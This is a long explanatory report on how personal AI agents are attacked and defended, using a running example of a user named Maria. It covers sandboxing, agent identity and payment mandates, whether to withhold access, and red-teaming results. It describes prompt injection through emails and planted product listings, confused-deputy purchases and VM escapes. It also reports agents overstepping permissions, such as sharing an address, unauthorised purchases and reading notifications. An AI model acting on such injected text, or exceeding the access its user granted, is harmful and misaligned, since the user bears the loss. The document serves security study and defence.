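These designs control how text affects the agent's decisions, but they don't stop a skill's script from reading a password file. Pirch and colleagues propose handling both problems the way operating systems do. They treat the model as the untrusted user, skills as the programs it runs, and the harness as the kernel, the core that controls what each program can access.

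Several familiar protections could limit what a hijacked agent can do. Each tool would get only the text it needs for its own step, as one program can't read another's memory. Skills would declare their permissions, as phone apps do. A single filter would cover every outgoing channel so that an attacker couldn't switch from a blocked channel to an open one. The agent could add to its logs but not rewrite them.

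To see how far existing agents were from this, the researchers ran 16 attacks against four of them at their recommended settings. The attacker could either message the agent or supply a skill, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Type | Successful attacks (of 16) | Successful attacks on the sandbox (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Full-featured | 16 | 5 |
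| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 | 1 |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 | 1 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small | 7 | 0 |

The sandbox column covers attempts to reach things like stored credentials, settings and the agent's own code. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, so the drop from five to one is decent evidence that an outside barrier helps even when the agent inside is unchanged. NemoClaw did much less to stop attacks between tasks and users inside the barrier. IronClaw's score slightly overstates its security, because four of the attacks didn't apply to its smaller set of features.

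An attacker could make all four agents send messages to outsiders, which is what the dishonest seller needs. All four also let one user obtain another's session data, though that matters less to Maria if nobody else can talk to her agent. Pirch and colleagues tested the weaknesses but did not test an agent with all the protections they recommend. They expect permissions to cause a problem already seen on phones, where people tire of the requests and grant an app more than it needs.

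## The case for new rules of identity and delegation

Sandboxes, labels and monitors all run on the agent's side. Maria's mail provider and shoe shop play little part in them, because they often can't tell whether a request comes from Maria or from software using her login. Identity specialists, who work on how people and programs prove who they are, want to fix this by having the service itself check which agent is calling, for whom and for what task, and refuse any request that doesn't pass. This check would still work if the agent's own software failed.

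### What a service can't see

According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, today's login systems assume that a person is acting directly. Services therefore lack a reliable way to check who authorised an order and with what limits, so anyone who hijacks an agent that uses Maria's password can do nearly everything she can do in the account. An OAuth token limits this access, but the mail provider still can't tell whether the agent is looking for last year's receipt or her tax letters.

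Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) raises the question of how investigators can tell, after something goes wrong, whether a person or their agent acted. If the agent used the person's own login to buy the wrong thing, the shop's log may show only that the person bought it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three facts that a service should be able to verify: that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for the specific action. With this information, a service could also treat agents more strictly than people. For example, a mail provider could hide password-reset messages from agents, so that a hijacked agent couldn't use Maria's mailbox to take over her other accounts. To apply this rule, the provider must be able to tell Maria's agent from Maria.

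### One purchase under the proposed rules

Most of the necessary parts already exist, and Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to combine them. The six authors, who work for companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, wrote their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Applied to Maria's running shoes, the approach might work like this, with invented limits on price and time:

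1. The operator gives Maria's agent its own identifier and a secret key for signing requests. The harness keeps the key, because the draft forbids giving the language model access to any credential.
2. Maria logs in at the shop herself and approves a task: this agent may buy one pair of running shoes for up to $150 by Friday. The shop's authorisation server, the program that issues its tokens, records this grant and gives the agent a token for it.
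3. When the agent is ready to order, it proves its identity with its key and trades that token for a narrower one. The new token allows one order of up to $150 at this shop and expires after ten minutes.
4. The shop checks the new token before accepting the order. The token names the agent and Maria separately, so the shop's records show that the agent placed the order and that it was acting for her.
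5. If Maria changes her mind, she cancels the grant. The server then issues no more tokens for it, while her password and her own login keep working.

The trade in step 3 is OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020. A program presents one token and receives another, which can cover a different service, fewer actions or a shorter time. Ordinary scopes are too coarse to specify the $150, but a 2023 extension to OAuth lets a token include details such as an amount and a payee.

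Kasselman and colleagues want tools to use token exchange too. A tool that needs a second service should trade the token it received for a new one, because passing the original along gives a thief more places to steal it. They recommend that tokens used inside a large service be valid for a single transaction, so that someone who finds one in a log file can't reuse it with a higher amount.

The draft also requires the authorisation server to confirm Maria's approval itself, for instance through an app on her phone, before it grants the access. Approval in the agent's own window isn't enough, because someone who has stolen a token can bypass the agent's software.

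Cancelling a grant may not take effect at once. Some tokens contain everything a service needs to verify them, so the service may never check with the authorisation server that the grant still stands. The draft tells services to stop accepting a token promptly once they are notified that it has been revoked, but subscribing to these notices is optional. If a service doesn't subscribe, access ends when the token expires after ten minutes.

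### A stolen key and a stolen token

Kasselman and colleagues advise against API keys for agents, partly because a key doesn't identify who is using it and is hard to replace. If Maria's shop issued such keys, a stolen one would be much more useful to a thief than a token that expires after ten minutes.

| | API key with full access and no expiry | Ten-minute token for one order |
|---|---|---|
| How long it works | Until somebody cancels it | Ten minutes at most |
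| What the thief can buy | Anything the account and its saved card allow, repeatedly | One order of up to $150 |
| What the thief can read | Her address and order history | Only what the shop shows while taking the order |
| Whether a copy is enough | Yes | No, if the shop also demands proof of the agent's secret key |
| How Maria stops it | She finds and cancels the key, which also cuts off anything else that uses it | She cancels the grant or waits |

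Short lifetimes help most against malware that steals the credentials it finds and then exits. If Maria's agent makes three purchases a month, a valid order token exists for 30 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. Malware that arrived at a random moment would find one about once in 1,440 attempts, but it would find a permanent API key every time.

That comparison understates the risk, because the agent also holds the longer-lived grant and its own secret key. A thief who copied both could request a new order token until Friday. Special hardware can keep the secret key from leaving the machine, but the draft doesn't require it. Even with that hardware, malware that stays on the machine may still get the agent's software to sign requests for the malware. In either case, the grant limits the thief to one pair of shoes.

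### Signed proof of what the buyer wanted

A card payment also involves a bank, a card network and often a wallet provider, and each may later want evidence of what Maria agreed to. Payment companies are therefore developing signed records of a buyer's intent. A digital signature lets others check which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), these records are called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains how version 0.2, released in April 2026, handles a purchase while the buyer is away. Before Maria leaves, she sees two "open" mandates on a screen that no language model controls. One limits what the agent may buy, and the other how it may pay. Once she approves them, they name her agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

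The agent later fills a basket, and the shop signs the final checkout. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can attach Maria's payment to a different basket. The shop checks one mandate and the wallet provider checks the other, and each confirms that the purchase is within her limits.

Mastercard and Google developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, which combines the buyer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 is used to define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent to prove it to a bank or shop that wasn't present when it was given.

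Limits that span several purchases are harder to enforce. Suppose Maria allows $200 a month and her agent spends $150 at each of two shops. Each order is within the limit, and neither shop knows about the other. EMVCo (2026), which writes technical specifications for card payments, has proposed "Intent Services", a shared record that shops, banks and others could consult and update before, during and after a purchase.

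### The proposals in late 2026

Identity specialists largely agree that agents don't need a new login system. *Authenticated Delegation* says agents could get access in much the same way that a calendar app does today. The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, and its paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, ed., 2025) also recommends starting from OAuth.

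NIST, the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month it also published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project that would adapt existing standards and examine how to trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

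FIDO started a working group on agent authentication in April, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. FIDO's payments group, which Mastercard and Visa chair, is developing AP2 and Verifiable Intent further.

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* | Research paper that others can build on |
| OpenID Foundation paper (South) | Guidance and a list of open problems, not a specification |
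| NIST concept paper (Booth and colleagues) | Comments closed on 2 April; NIST scheduled a talk on its next steps for 10 November |
| IETF draft (Kasselman and colleagues) | A working group adopted it, and a successor draft replaced it by September |
| FIDO Alliance groups | Developing specifications since April |
| EMVCo framework | First draft; public review closed on 30 September |

No shop has to follow any of these yet. EMVCo's could become the hardest to ignore, because six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, own the organisation (Subscription Insider, *AI Agents Raise a New Question*). The networks also have a commercial reason to reassure buyers. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

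The schemes could also become too numerous. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists two more, a checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants. Some schemes do different jobs and could work together, but a small shop might have to support several. Paul Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (August 2026) proposes a way for Anthropic and other companies that host many agents to set up trust with a service once instead of separately for each agent, which would make adoption easier for both sides.

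### A valid token for the wrong purchase

Critics object that none of this stops a hijacked agent from misusing authority it has. Suppose the dishonest seller now sells through the shop's marketplace. He gets Maria's agent to choose his shoes, which cost $149 and are worth $60. The agent proves its identity, presents a valid token and places one order for running shoes under $150, so the order passes all the shop's checks.

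The agent is again a confused deputy. More accurate identification wouldn't help, because the right agent is acting for the right person. A signed record could even make things worse for Maria. If she disputes the charge, the seller can show that she authorised running shoes for up to $150, and her bank may find that more convincing than her complaint.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes the same objection to AP2, whose mandates protect the payment but not the reasoning that led to it. AP2's own security document states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and the protocol relies on signed limits to contain the damage.

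In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) planted text in product listings that AP2's sample shopping agent would read. When the agent ran on its default model, a small Google model, planted instructions got it to request another customer's payment details in 90% of 50 trials and corrupted the basket in 56% of another 50. When it ran on that model's successor, a false claim about a cheaper product, for example about its availability, led it to recommend a more expensive one in 73.3% of 90 trials.

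The first two figures are for instructions that the researchers reworded over three rounds. The original wordings succeeded 32% and 14% of the time. An ordinary access check at the wallet provider would stop the agent from getting another customer's details, whatever the model does. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so these experiments show weaknesses in sample software, not losses to real buyers.

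The false claim is the hardest of the three attacks to stop, because it contains no instruction for a model to ignore. It succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2% of trials, but against GPT-5.5 in 41.1%. Claude Opus 5 often avoided it by asking the merchant to confirm availability or by suggesting a third product. People believe false claims from sellers too, but Maria might have looked at another shop first, while her agent may decide from whatever the seller wrote.

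### How far signed limits help

Supporters of signed limits reply that the limits can reduce the damage from a hijacking without detecting it. Louck and colleagues tested two limits that AP2 supports, a list of approved payees and a maximum price, against baskets and recommendations that attacks had corrupted on 27 models.

| What the attack did | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to someone else | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
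| Raised the price above the one displayed | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price stopped all of them |
| Steered the agent to a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them; a generous one didn't |
| Added an unrequested item without changing the total | 597 | Neither limit stopped them |

With the tightest settings, the two limits stopped 1,735 of the 2,332 cases, or 74%. That share depends on the mix of attacks the researchers chose. A limit works when the attack has to change something the buyer specified. Louck and colleagues propose catching the unrequested items by comparing the basket with the products the agent had seen, a check that AP2 lacks.

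The limits also have no effect unless someone sets them. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the buyer present left them empty. Its sample for purchases in the buyer's absence, where limits matter more, did set them, but an operator who copied the first sample would get signatures without any limits.

To counter the false claim, the researchers propose asking the buyer whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. In one test, this check flagged all 68 baskets, as expected, because every attack promoted a more expensive product. It also flagged all 16 legitimate premium purchases where the buyer hadn't stated a budget, but none of the eight where the buyer had.

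The researchers argue that stating a budget removes the needless questions without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic because, as they describe the rule, a stated budget counts as approval. If Maria allows $150 and the best match costs $90, the seller can move her to a $149 pair without triggering a question. The budget caps her extra cost at $60, which is far better than giving a hijacked agent free use of her card, but it can't make the agent choose well within that limit.

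Signed limits help much less with private mail. Software can check a purchase's price against a spending limit and its payee against an approved list, but an email search has neither a price nor a payee. A mail provider could issue a token that only gives access to one shop's messages for ten minutes, so an agent hijacked during the shoe errand couldn't read the tax letters. Providers would have to build permissions that narrow, and they wouldn't protect the letters when Maria asked for help with her taxes, because the agent would then need to read them.

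Many of the jobs people want a personal agent to do also have no clear end. If Maria asks hers to keep her inbox in order, it needs access to the whole inbox every day. A thief who copies a ten-minute access token can use it only until it expires. But the agent's software can keep renewing the token, so an attacker who hijacks the agent has the same access as with a permanent key.

Somebody also has to turn Maria's request into limits. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to do this before the agent asks for access, but their draft doesn't cover the method. If the agent's model proposes the limits before it reads any outside text, a seller's listing can't widen them, just as an email can't add steps to a CaMeL plan. A poisoned note in the agent's memory could still widen them, and Maria would have to notice the change when she approved the agent's request for access.

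Her shop may also have little reason to start accepting task tokens soon. Until it does, an agent like Muse has to use her login and fill in the shop's forms as she would, and the shop learns nothing about the task. The agent's operator may even prefer this, since a shop that can recognise agents can also turn them away.

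## The case for withholding access for now

Some security specialists think Maria shouldn't give any agent access to her mail, money or health records until the protections improve. They can argue this without showing that an attack on her is likely, because she has no good way to find out how likely one is and couldn't undo the worst results.

### Why waiting might pay

OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever completely solve prompt injection. People who advise caution can cite this, but it also implies that Maria will probably wait forever if she waits for a complete remedy. Waiting "for now" makes sense only if she expects the risk to fall, or at least expects to learn more about it.

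Suppose an agent saves Maria time worth $500 a year, and a leak of her whole mailbox would do her $20,000 of harm (both figures are invented). The agent is worth having if the chance of a leak is below 2.5% a year. At 1% she comes out $300 a year ahead on average, and at 5% she is $500 worse off. She can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, because benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed in tests, not how often anyone will attack her.

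Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, doubts that people can try an agent and then leave with nothing lost, which weakens the case for using one for a month to learn the risk. An agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, he says in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), and there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Users of OpenAI's Dots can stop these agents from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received.

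A one-month trial could expose ten years of Maria's mail, while waiting a year costs her $500 worth of convenience and she can still start next year. I think this difference is the best argument for waiting. It is much stronger for mail and health records than for money, because a leaked medical history can't be replaced.

### What users can't judge

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Within a day it had accepted an offer and given the buyer his home address, and a stranger turned up outside his house late at night. No attacker was involved. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected his profile, but he thought the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address. Maria could misread a permission like that too, since even a technology reviewer did.

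In another, disputed case, Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including messages, although he hadn't given it that access. Meta replied that this requires the user to turn on two separate settings. Aten says he turned on neither. Either Muse did something it shouldn't have been able to do, or Aten didn't know what he had allowed. Apple announced new controls for macOS in October, writing, without naming any product, that agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

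Operators could at least state the risks plainly. Meta decided to add a clearer safety warning to Muse only after an outside researcher reported a virtual machine flaw through its bounty programme, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). People had downloaded the app an estimated 2.8 million times in its first two weeks.

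Maria couldn't learn from even a good warning whether Meta had built Sentinel well, so she has to decide whether to trust the company. Gear Live (2026) calls Muse's design careful but notes that Meta settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011 and paid it a $5 billion penalty in 2019. Those cases were about privacy deception, so they are better evidence about how far to trust Meta's promises than about how well it can keep attackers out.

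### Pressure to release

Companies that compete for users have a reason to release an agent before it is ready. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several serious flaws in the weeks before Muse launched. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of their own virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases. Maria could not protect herself from a flaw like that by using Muse carefully.

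Staff began urgent work to strengthen Muse's security on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch. According to an internal post, this lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after customers started connecting their accounts. An anonymous source at Meta described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta responded that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

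There is only thin evidence that a breach is coming, since it consists of one anonymous employee's account of what colleagues believe. Koebler notes that a security push like this isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch, and Meta found these flaws itself. But the dates suggest that Meta prioritized the launch. Meta might have lost customers by delaying, since OpenAI introduced Dots the same month, whereas users would bear much of the harm from a breach.

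### Who advises what

When Patrick Wardle published a flaw he had found in Muse's Mac app, he wrote "Please don't install" because it was trivial to turn Muse into "the ultimate backdoor", according to Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026). He later confirmed that Meta had patched the flaw, but that isn't a recommendation to install the app, and he said he would present other vulnerabilities at a conference in November. His broader point, that an assistant can hold far more access than malware ordinarily gets, still applies after the patch. NebuSec's attack on Muse was still in the news on 24 November (Fadilpašić, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, 2026).

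Hed Kovetz, a co-founder of Silverfort, told CBS News in October that leading technology firms had rushed their agents to market without sufficient security. Silverfort sells identity security to companies, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He doesn't trust any commercial agent with his own mail, but he gives consumers the milder advice to be discreet about what they share. Andrew Grush, a technology writer who loves the idea of an AI that works silently in the background, won't be using Meta's Muse "anytime soon" either (Grush, *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, 2026).

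In late 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner told corporate security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. These browsers can act on websites where the user is logged in, so they carry many of the same risks as personal agents. Gartner's reasons include injected instructions, passwords lost to phishing sites and expensive mistaken purchases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*.

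Gartner's advice was meant to be temporary, since the report's title ends with "for Now". Dennis Xu, who co-wrote the report, says in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers* that companies should wait to run pilots until the technology is more secure and reliable, and then use staff who understand AI well and tasks that involve no sensitive data. He doesn't give a test for when it will be secure enough.

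Public bodies and charities have mostly recommended limiting agents' access rather than withholding it entirely. In July 2026 the Israeli news site ynet revealed a document in which the country's Privacy Protection Authority recommends strict cuts in permissions and warns about AI agents in people's email, which can contain personal correspondence, shopping habits and medical details (דוברוביצקי, *בלעדי*, 2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which helps journalists with digital security, writes that this "may be the most risky time in history" to give agents access to sensitive code and data. It advises people who use them anyway to keep permissions extremely limited and to have several backups.

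### Three degrees of restraint

Maria could follow this advice in three ways. She could give an agent no access. She could let it read her real mail and calendar but not change anything, send anything or pay. Or she could give it its own accounts, perhaps a new email address, a new shop account and a prepaid card with $200 on it. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* recommends a similar approach for companies that allow pilots of OpenClaw, using separate accounts with restricted permissions on a dedicated device or virtual machine.

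| | No access | Read-only access to her real accounts | Separate accounts, $200 balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller's email makes the agent look for her tax letters | Her agent can't reach them | It can read them, and can leak them if it can open web pages | It finds only what she has forwarded |
| A hijacked agent buys things | Impossible | Impossible, unless the hijacker gets into her shop account | She loses $200 at most |
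| A hijacked agent deletes her calendar | Impossible | Impossible | It has only the dates she gave it |
| It writes to people in her name | Impossible | Impossible through her mail account | It can write only from the new address, which her friends don't know |
| A thief steals the operator's credentials | Hers aren't there | The thief can read all her mail | The thief gets a nearly empty mailbox and up to $200 |
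| The running shoes | She orders them herself | The agent finds the size and the travel date, and she orders | The agent orders them, once she has forwarded the receipt and told it the date |

As a compromise, read-only access fits the argument for waiting worst. It prevents purchases and deleted appointments, which Maria could often put right, but a hijacked agent could still leak her mail or use the password-reset links in it. Confining the agent's browser would remove most of that risk, but the agent could then no longer compare prices.

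Separate accounts protect much better against irreversible losses, and the agent can still finish the errand. A hijacked agent could still pass on the delivery address that the shop needs, though Maria could use a pick-up point. The main drawback is that the agent can't sort her inbox or answer her colleagues. The protection also weakens if she forwards more and more of her mail or lets the card top up automatically. This approach doesn't work well for health records. She could share a single test result, but the agent can't give advice that depends on her whole history without seeing all of it.

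Even refusing all access doesn't protect Maria completely. Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". If Maria's accountant connects an agent to the office mailbox, that agent can read the tax letters she sent there.

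### Replies

Supporters of agents can say that people already handle passwords less safely, by reusing them, keeping them in a notes app or texting them to relatives. Muse's credential store is probably safer than any of these. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants Maria to refuse agents all access but doesn't mind the notes app. But it justifies connecting an agent only if the agent replaces the bad habit, and usually the agent would just be one more place that has her password. The argument has some force in the case of read-only access through OAuth, which doesn't require a password and so may be safer than what people do now. It doesn't apply to separate accounts, because Maria wouldn't be sharing any of her existing passwords.

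A more serious objection, from Anthropic, is that people forbidden to use an agent tend to use an unmanaged one. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology "has already infiltrated every corner of the enterprise". An employee can connect Muse to a work mailbox today, and Columbus found no administrator's console or central log where the employer could see what Muse does there.

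This objection is strong against an employer that bans all access, or a campaign telling millions of people to refuse it. It has little force against Maria's own decision to wait, since she is unlikely to install OpenClaw after choosing not to. Read-only access solves only part of the problem, because staff who want an agent to send messages and make purchases may still use an unapproved one. Separate accounts largely avoid the problem by giving staff an agent that can do both.

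Many people may already prefer to use agents while withholding some access. In a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details even for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, 2026). The share who were uncomfortable ranged from 34% among Millennials to 65% among Boomers. People who report discomfort in a survey may not act on it.

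The third reply is that careful use teaches defenders what to fix, and Robb's case supports it. Meta contacted him to discuss what went wrong, and engineers who know exactly what "always allow" covers might never have noticed the problem. If everyone refused all access, such faults would be much harder to find. But defenders can learn a lot without most people connecting their real accounts. A separate Marketplace account with a pick-up address would have revealed the same misunderstanding, and read-only access would at least show how agents respond to real mail.

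Accounts that hold little of value can't show how determined thieves behave, because thieves have little reason to attack them. Learning that requires putting valuable accounts at risk. Operators could pay volunteers who understand the risks to do this, much as they already pay researchers who report flaws.

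## Can hijacking be made rare enough? What red teams find

Maria could decide about an agent more easily if she knew how often attacks that reach it succeed. Red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses before criminals do, try to measure this. Agents have become much better at resisting their attacks since 2024, and in some recent tests no attack succeeded. But a success rate is an average over only the attacks that testers tried, and a criminal needs just one message that works.

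### How a red team works

Suppose the operator of Maria's agent wants a red team to test whether a stranger's email can make the agent leak her tax letters. The team and the operator first agree which systems the team may attack, by what means and for how long. Attacking a system without permission can be a crime, and a test of an agent can easily reach the mail provider and shop it connects to, which haven't given permission. Many teams therefore build imitation shops and mail servers.

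The team also needs a fake Maria, with a few years of plausible mail, a card that can't be charged and credentials that don't give access to anything. Each fake secret contains a unique string. If that string turns up on the attackers' server, the team knows that the agent leaked it, and no real person has lost anything.

Next, the team picks the attacker's goals. OpenAI lists eight classes of failure for companies to test, including prompt injection, memory poisoning and tampering with logs. It recommends planting the harmful instructions in content that is otherwise useful to the agent.

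Red-team results depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack. If the agent tries to send the letters and a network rule stops it, the model has failed but Maria has lost nothing. OpenAI distinguishes an attempted action from its completed impact, and a test of a whole product should count only completed harm.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, used a broader definition of a successful attack in their February benchmark of OpenClaw. They hosted their own websites and tools, planted marked files and credentials, and prepared an attack for each of 131 skills, 22 of which send messages and 18 of which handle money. An attack succeeds if a marked secret appears anywhere in the record of the run, if the agent takes a forbidden action, or if harm occurs after the attacker has stopped sending anything. A secret therefore counts as leaked as soon as the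 agent opens the file containing it. A test that counted only secrets that reached the attacker would probably give a lower success rate for the same agent. The researchers found critical weaknesses in how OpenClaw handles requests, tools and memory.

A careful red team also runs the same tasks without any attack, because agents sometimes do harm on their own, and blaming all of that harm on the team's emails would overstate the attack's success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, produced an unwanted outcome such as an unauthorised purchase in 3.0% of runs, even with its usual rules about when to ask the user.

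Testers then attack the agent, reading its reply to each failed attempt and revising the message, as a criminal with his own copy of the agent would. They also repeat the same message, because a model's output varies from run to run and an email that fails once may succeed later. After the operator repairs a weakness, the testers retry the original attack and variations of it, since a hasty repair may block only the exact wording they reported. They give the operator time to protect its users before publishing, and they leave out the text that worked.

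### Benchmarks, competitions and bounties

Few tests include all of these steps. The most common types of test differ mainly in who attacks and how much of the product they attack.

| Test | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Every model faces the same saved attacks | Cheap, and anyone can repeat it | The attacks don't adapt, and developers can train against them |
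| Public competition | Many people attack several models for prizes | A wide range of ideas | People concentrate on whatever wins prizes |
| Automated attacker | A model writes attacks, reads the responses and revises | Thousands of attempts | It may miss the same things as the model it attacks |
| Exercise on a live product | Invited testers attack the agent with its real defences | Covers approvals and isolation too | Few attempts, and hard to repeat |
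| Bug bounty | Outsiders look for flaws and the company pays for valid reports | Finds flaws nobody thought to test for | Nobody counts the failed attempts, so it gives no success rate |

Many of these tests come from the same few organisations. Gray Swan, the security firm that supplied the benchmark for Claude Opus 4.7, also runs public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on one of these competitions, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes for AI security.

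Companies disagree about whether people or programs make better attackers. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind. Against the older model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Anthropic has written that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. Both could be right, because a program can try far more variations on a known trick, while a person may be more likely to think of one that isn't in anyone's training data.

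OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, which then learn to resist the attacks it finds. That is a sensible use of it, but attacks from another source are a better test of the trained models, because they have already been trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

### What Meta pays for

Koebler reports that Meta will pay $300,000, the highest payout on its bounty site, to anyone who finds a way to break out of a user's virtual machine in Muse. Meta's top risk category for Muse covers attackers who use such an escape to reach its production services or internal networks. Microsoft offers a comparable sum, up to $250,000, for a similar escape from its virtualisation software, Hyper-V.

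Meta's *Payout guidelines* treat the published amounts for its other products as maximums. Staff deduct money for anything that makes a flaw less dangerous, and they alone decide how much.

Meta tells researchers to use test accounts. If a flaw doesn't show up on a test account, they may use a real account they are authorised to use, though not for automated testing. They may not interact with anybody else's account without that person's written consent. Meta promises not to sue over accidental or good-faith violations. If a third party sues a researcher who kept to the rules, Meta will make it known that it authorised the work.

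These rules keep researchers from experimenting on Maria, but they also limit what a bounty can measure. A researcher can email his own Muse as often as he likes, but he can't send the same email to 10,000 strangers to see how many of their agents obey, which is what a fraudster would want to know.

### What the early tests found

AgentDojo began in 2024 as a test of attacks, and researchers also use it to measure the drawbacks of defences. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues combined its tasks with attackers' goals to get 629 attack cases. Their attacks succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time, and adding a detector for injected text brought that down to 8%.

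In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute showed how much such figures depend on the attacker's skill. Working with red teamers from its British counterpart, it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. When the institute tried each attack 25 times instead of once, average success rose from 57% to 80%.

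Later that year, Gray Swan and the UK institute published the results of a much larger competition. People made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts worked, only about 3%, but nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in October 2025, did the most to weaken confidence in published defences. They tested 12 defences against injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the original tests had used attacks written before the defence existed. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

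This history is the main reason security researchers distrust a low score on a fixed benchmark. It doesn't show that today's models are equally weak, because developers have since trained them against attackers who adapt.

### The newest figures

OpenAI's models became much more resistant to indirect injection during 2026. In the company's GPT-Red tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79%. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which also reports the 3.77% figure, points out that such a percentage isn't the probability of a real breach.

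Anthropic's models have improved too. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% with Claude Opus 5, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5.5 followed in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

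| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, average per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 saved attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 saved attacks, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

In the last two rows, the companies used different selections of attacks, so the results don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as GPT-6 Astra. The count of 1,130 comes from TechFeed, which also says this benchmark replaced an older Gray Swan test that Claude models had almost saturated. OpenAI has also dropped two of its own older injection tests because recent models pass them easily. Scores on a fixed test tend to fall close to zero, and developers then need a harder test to see any difference between models.

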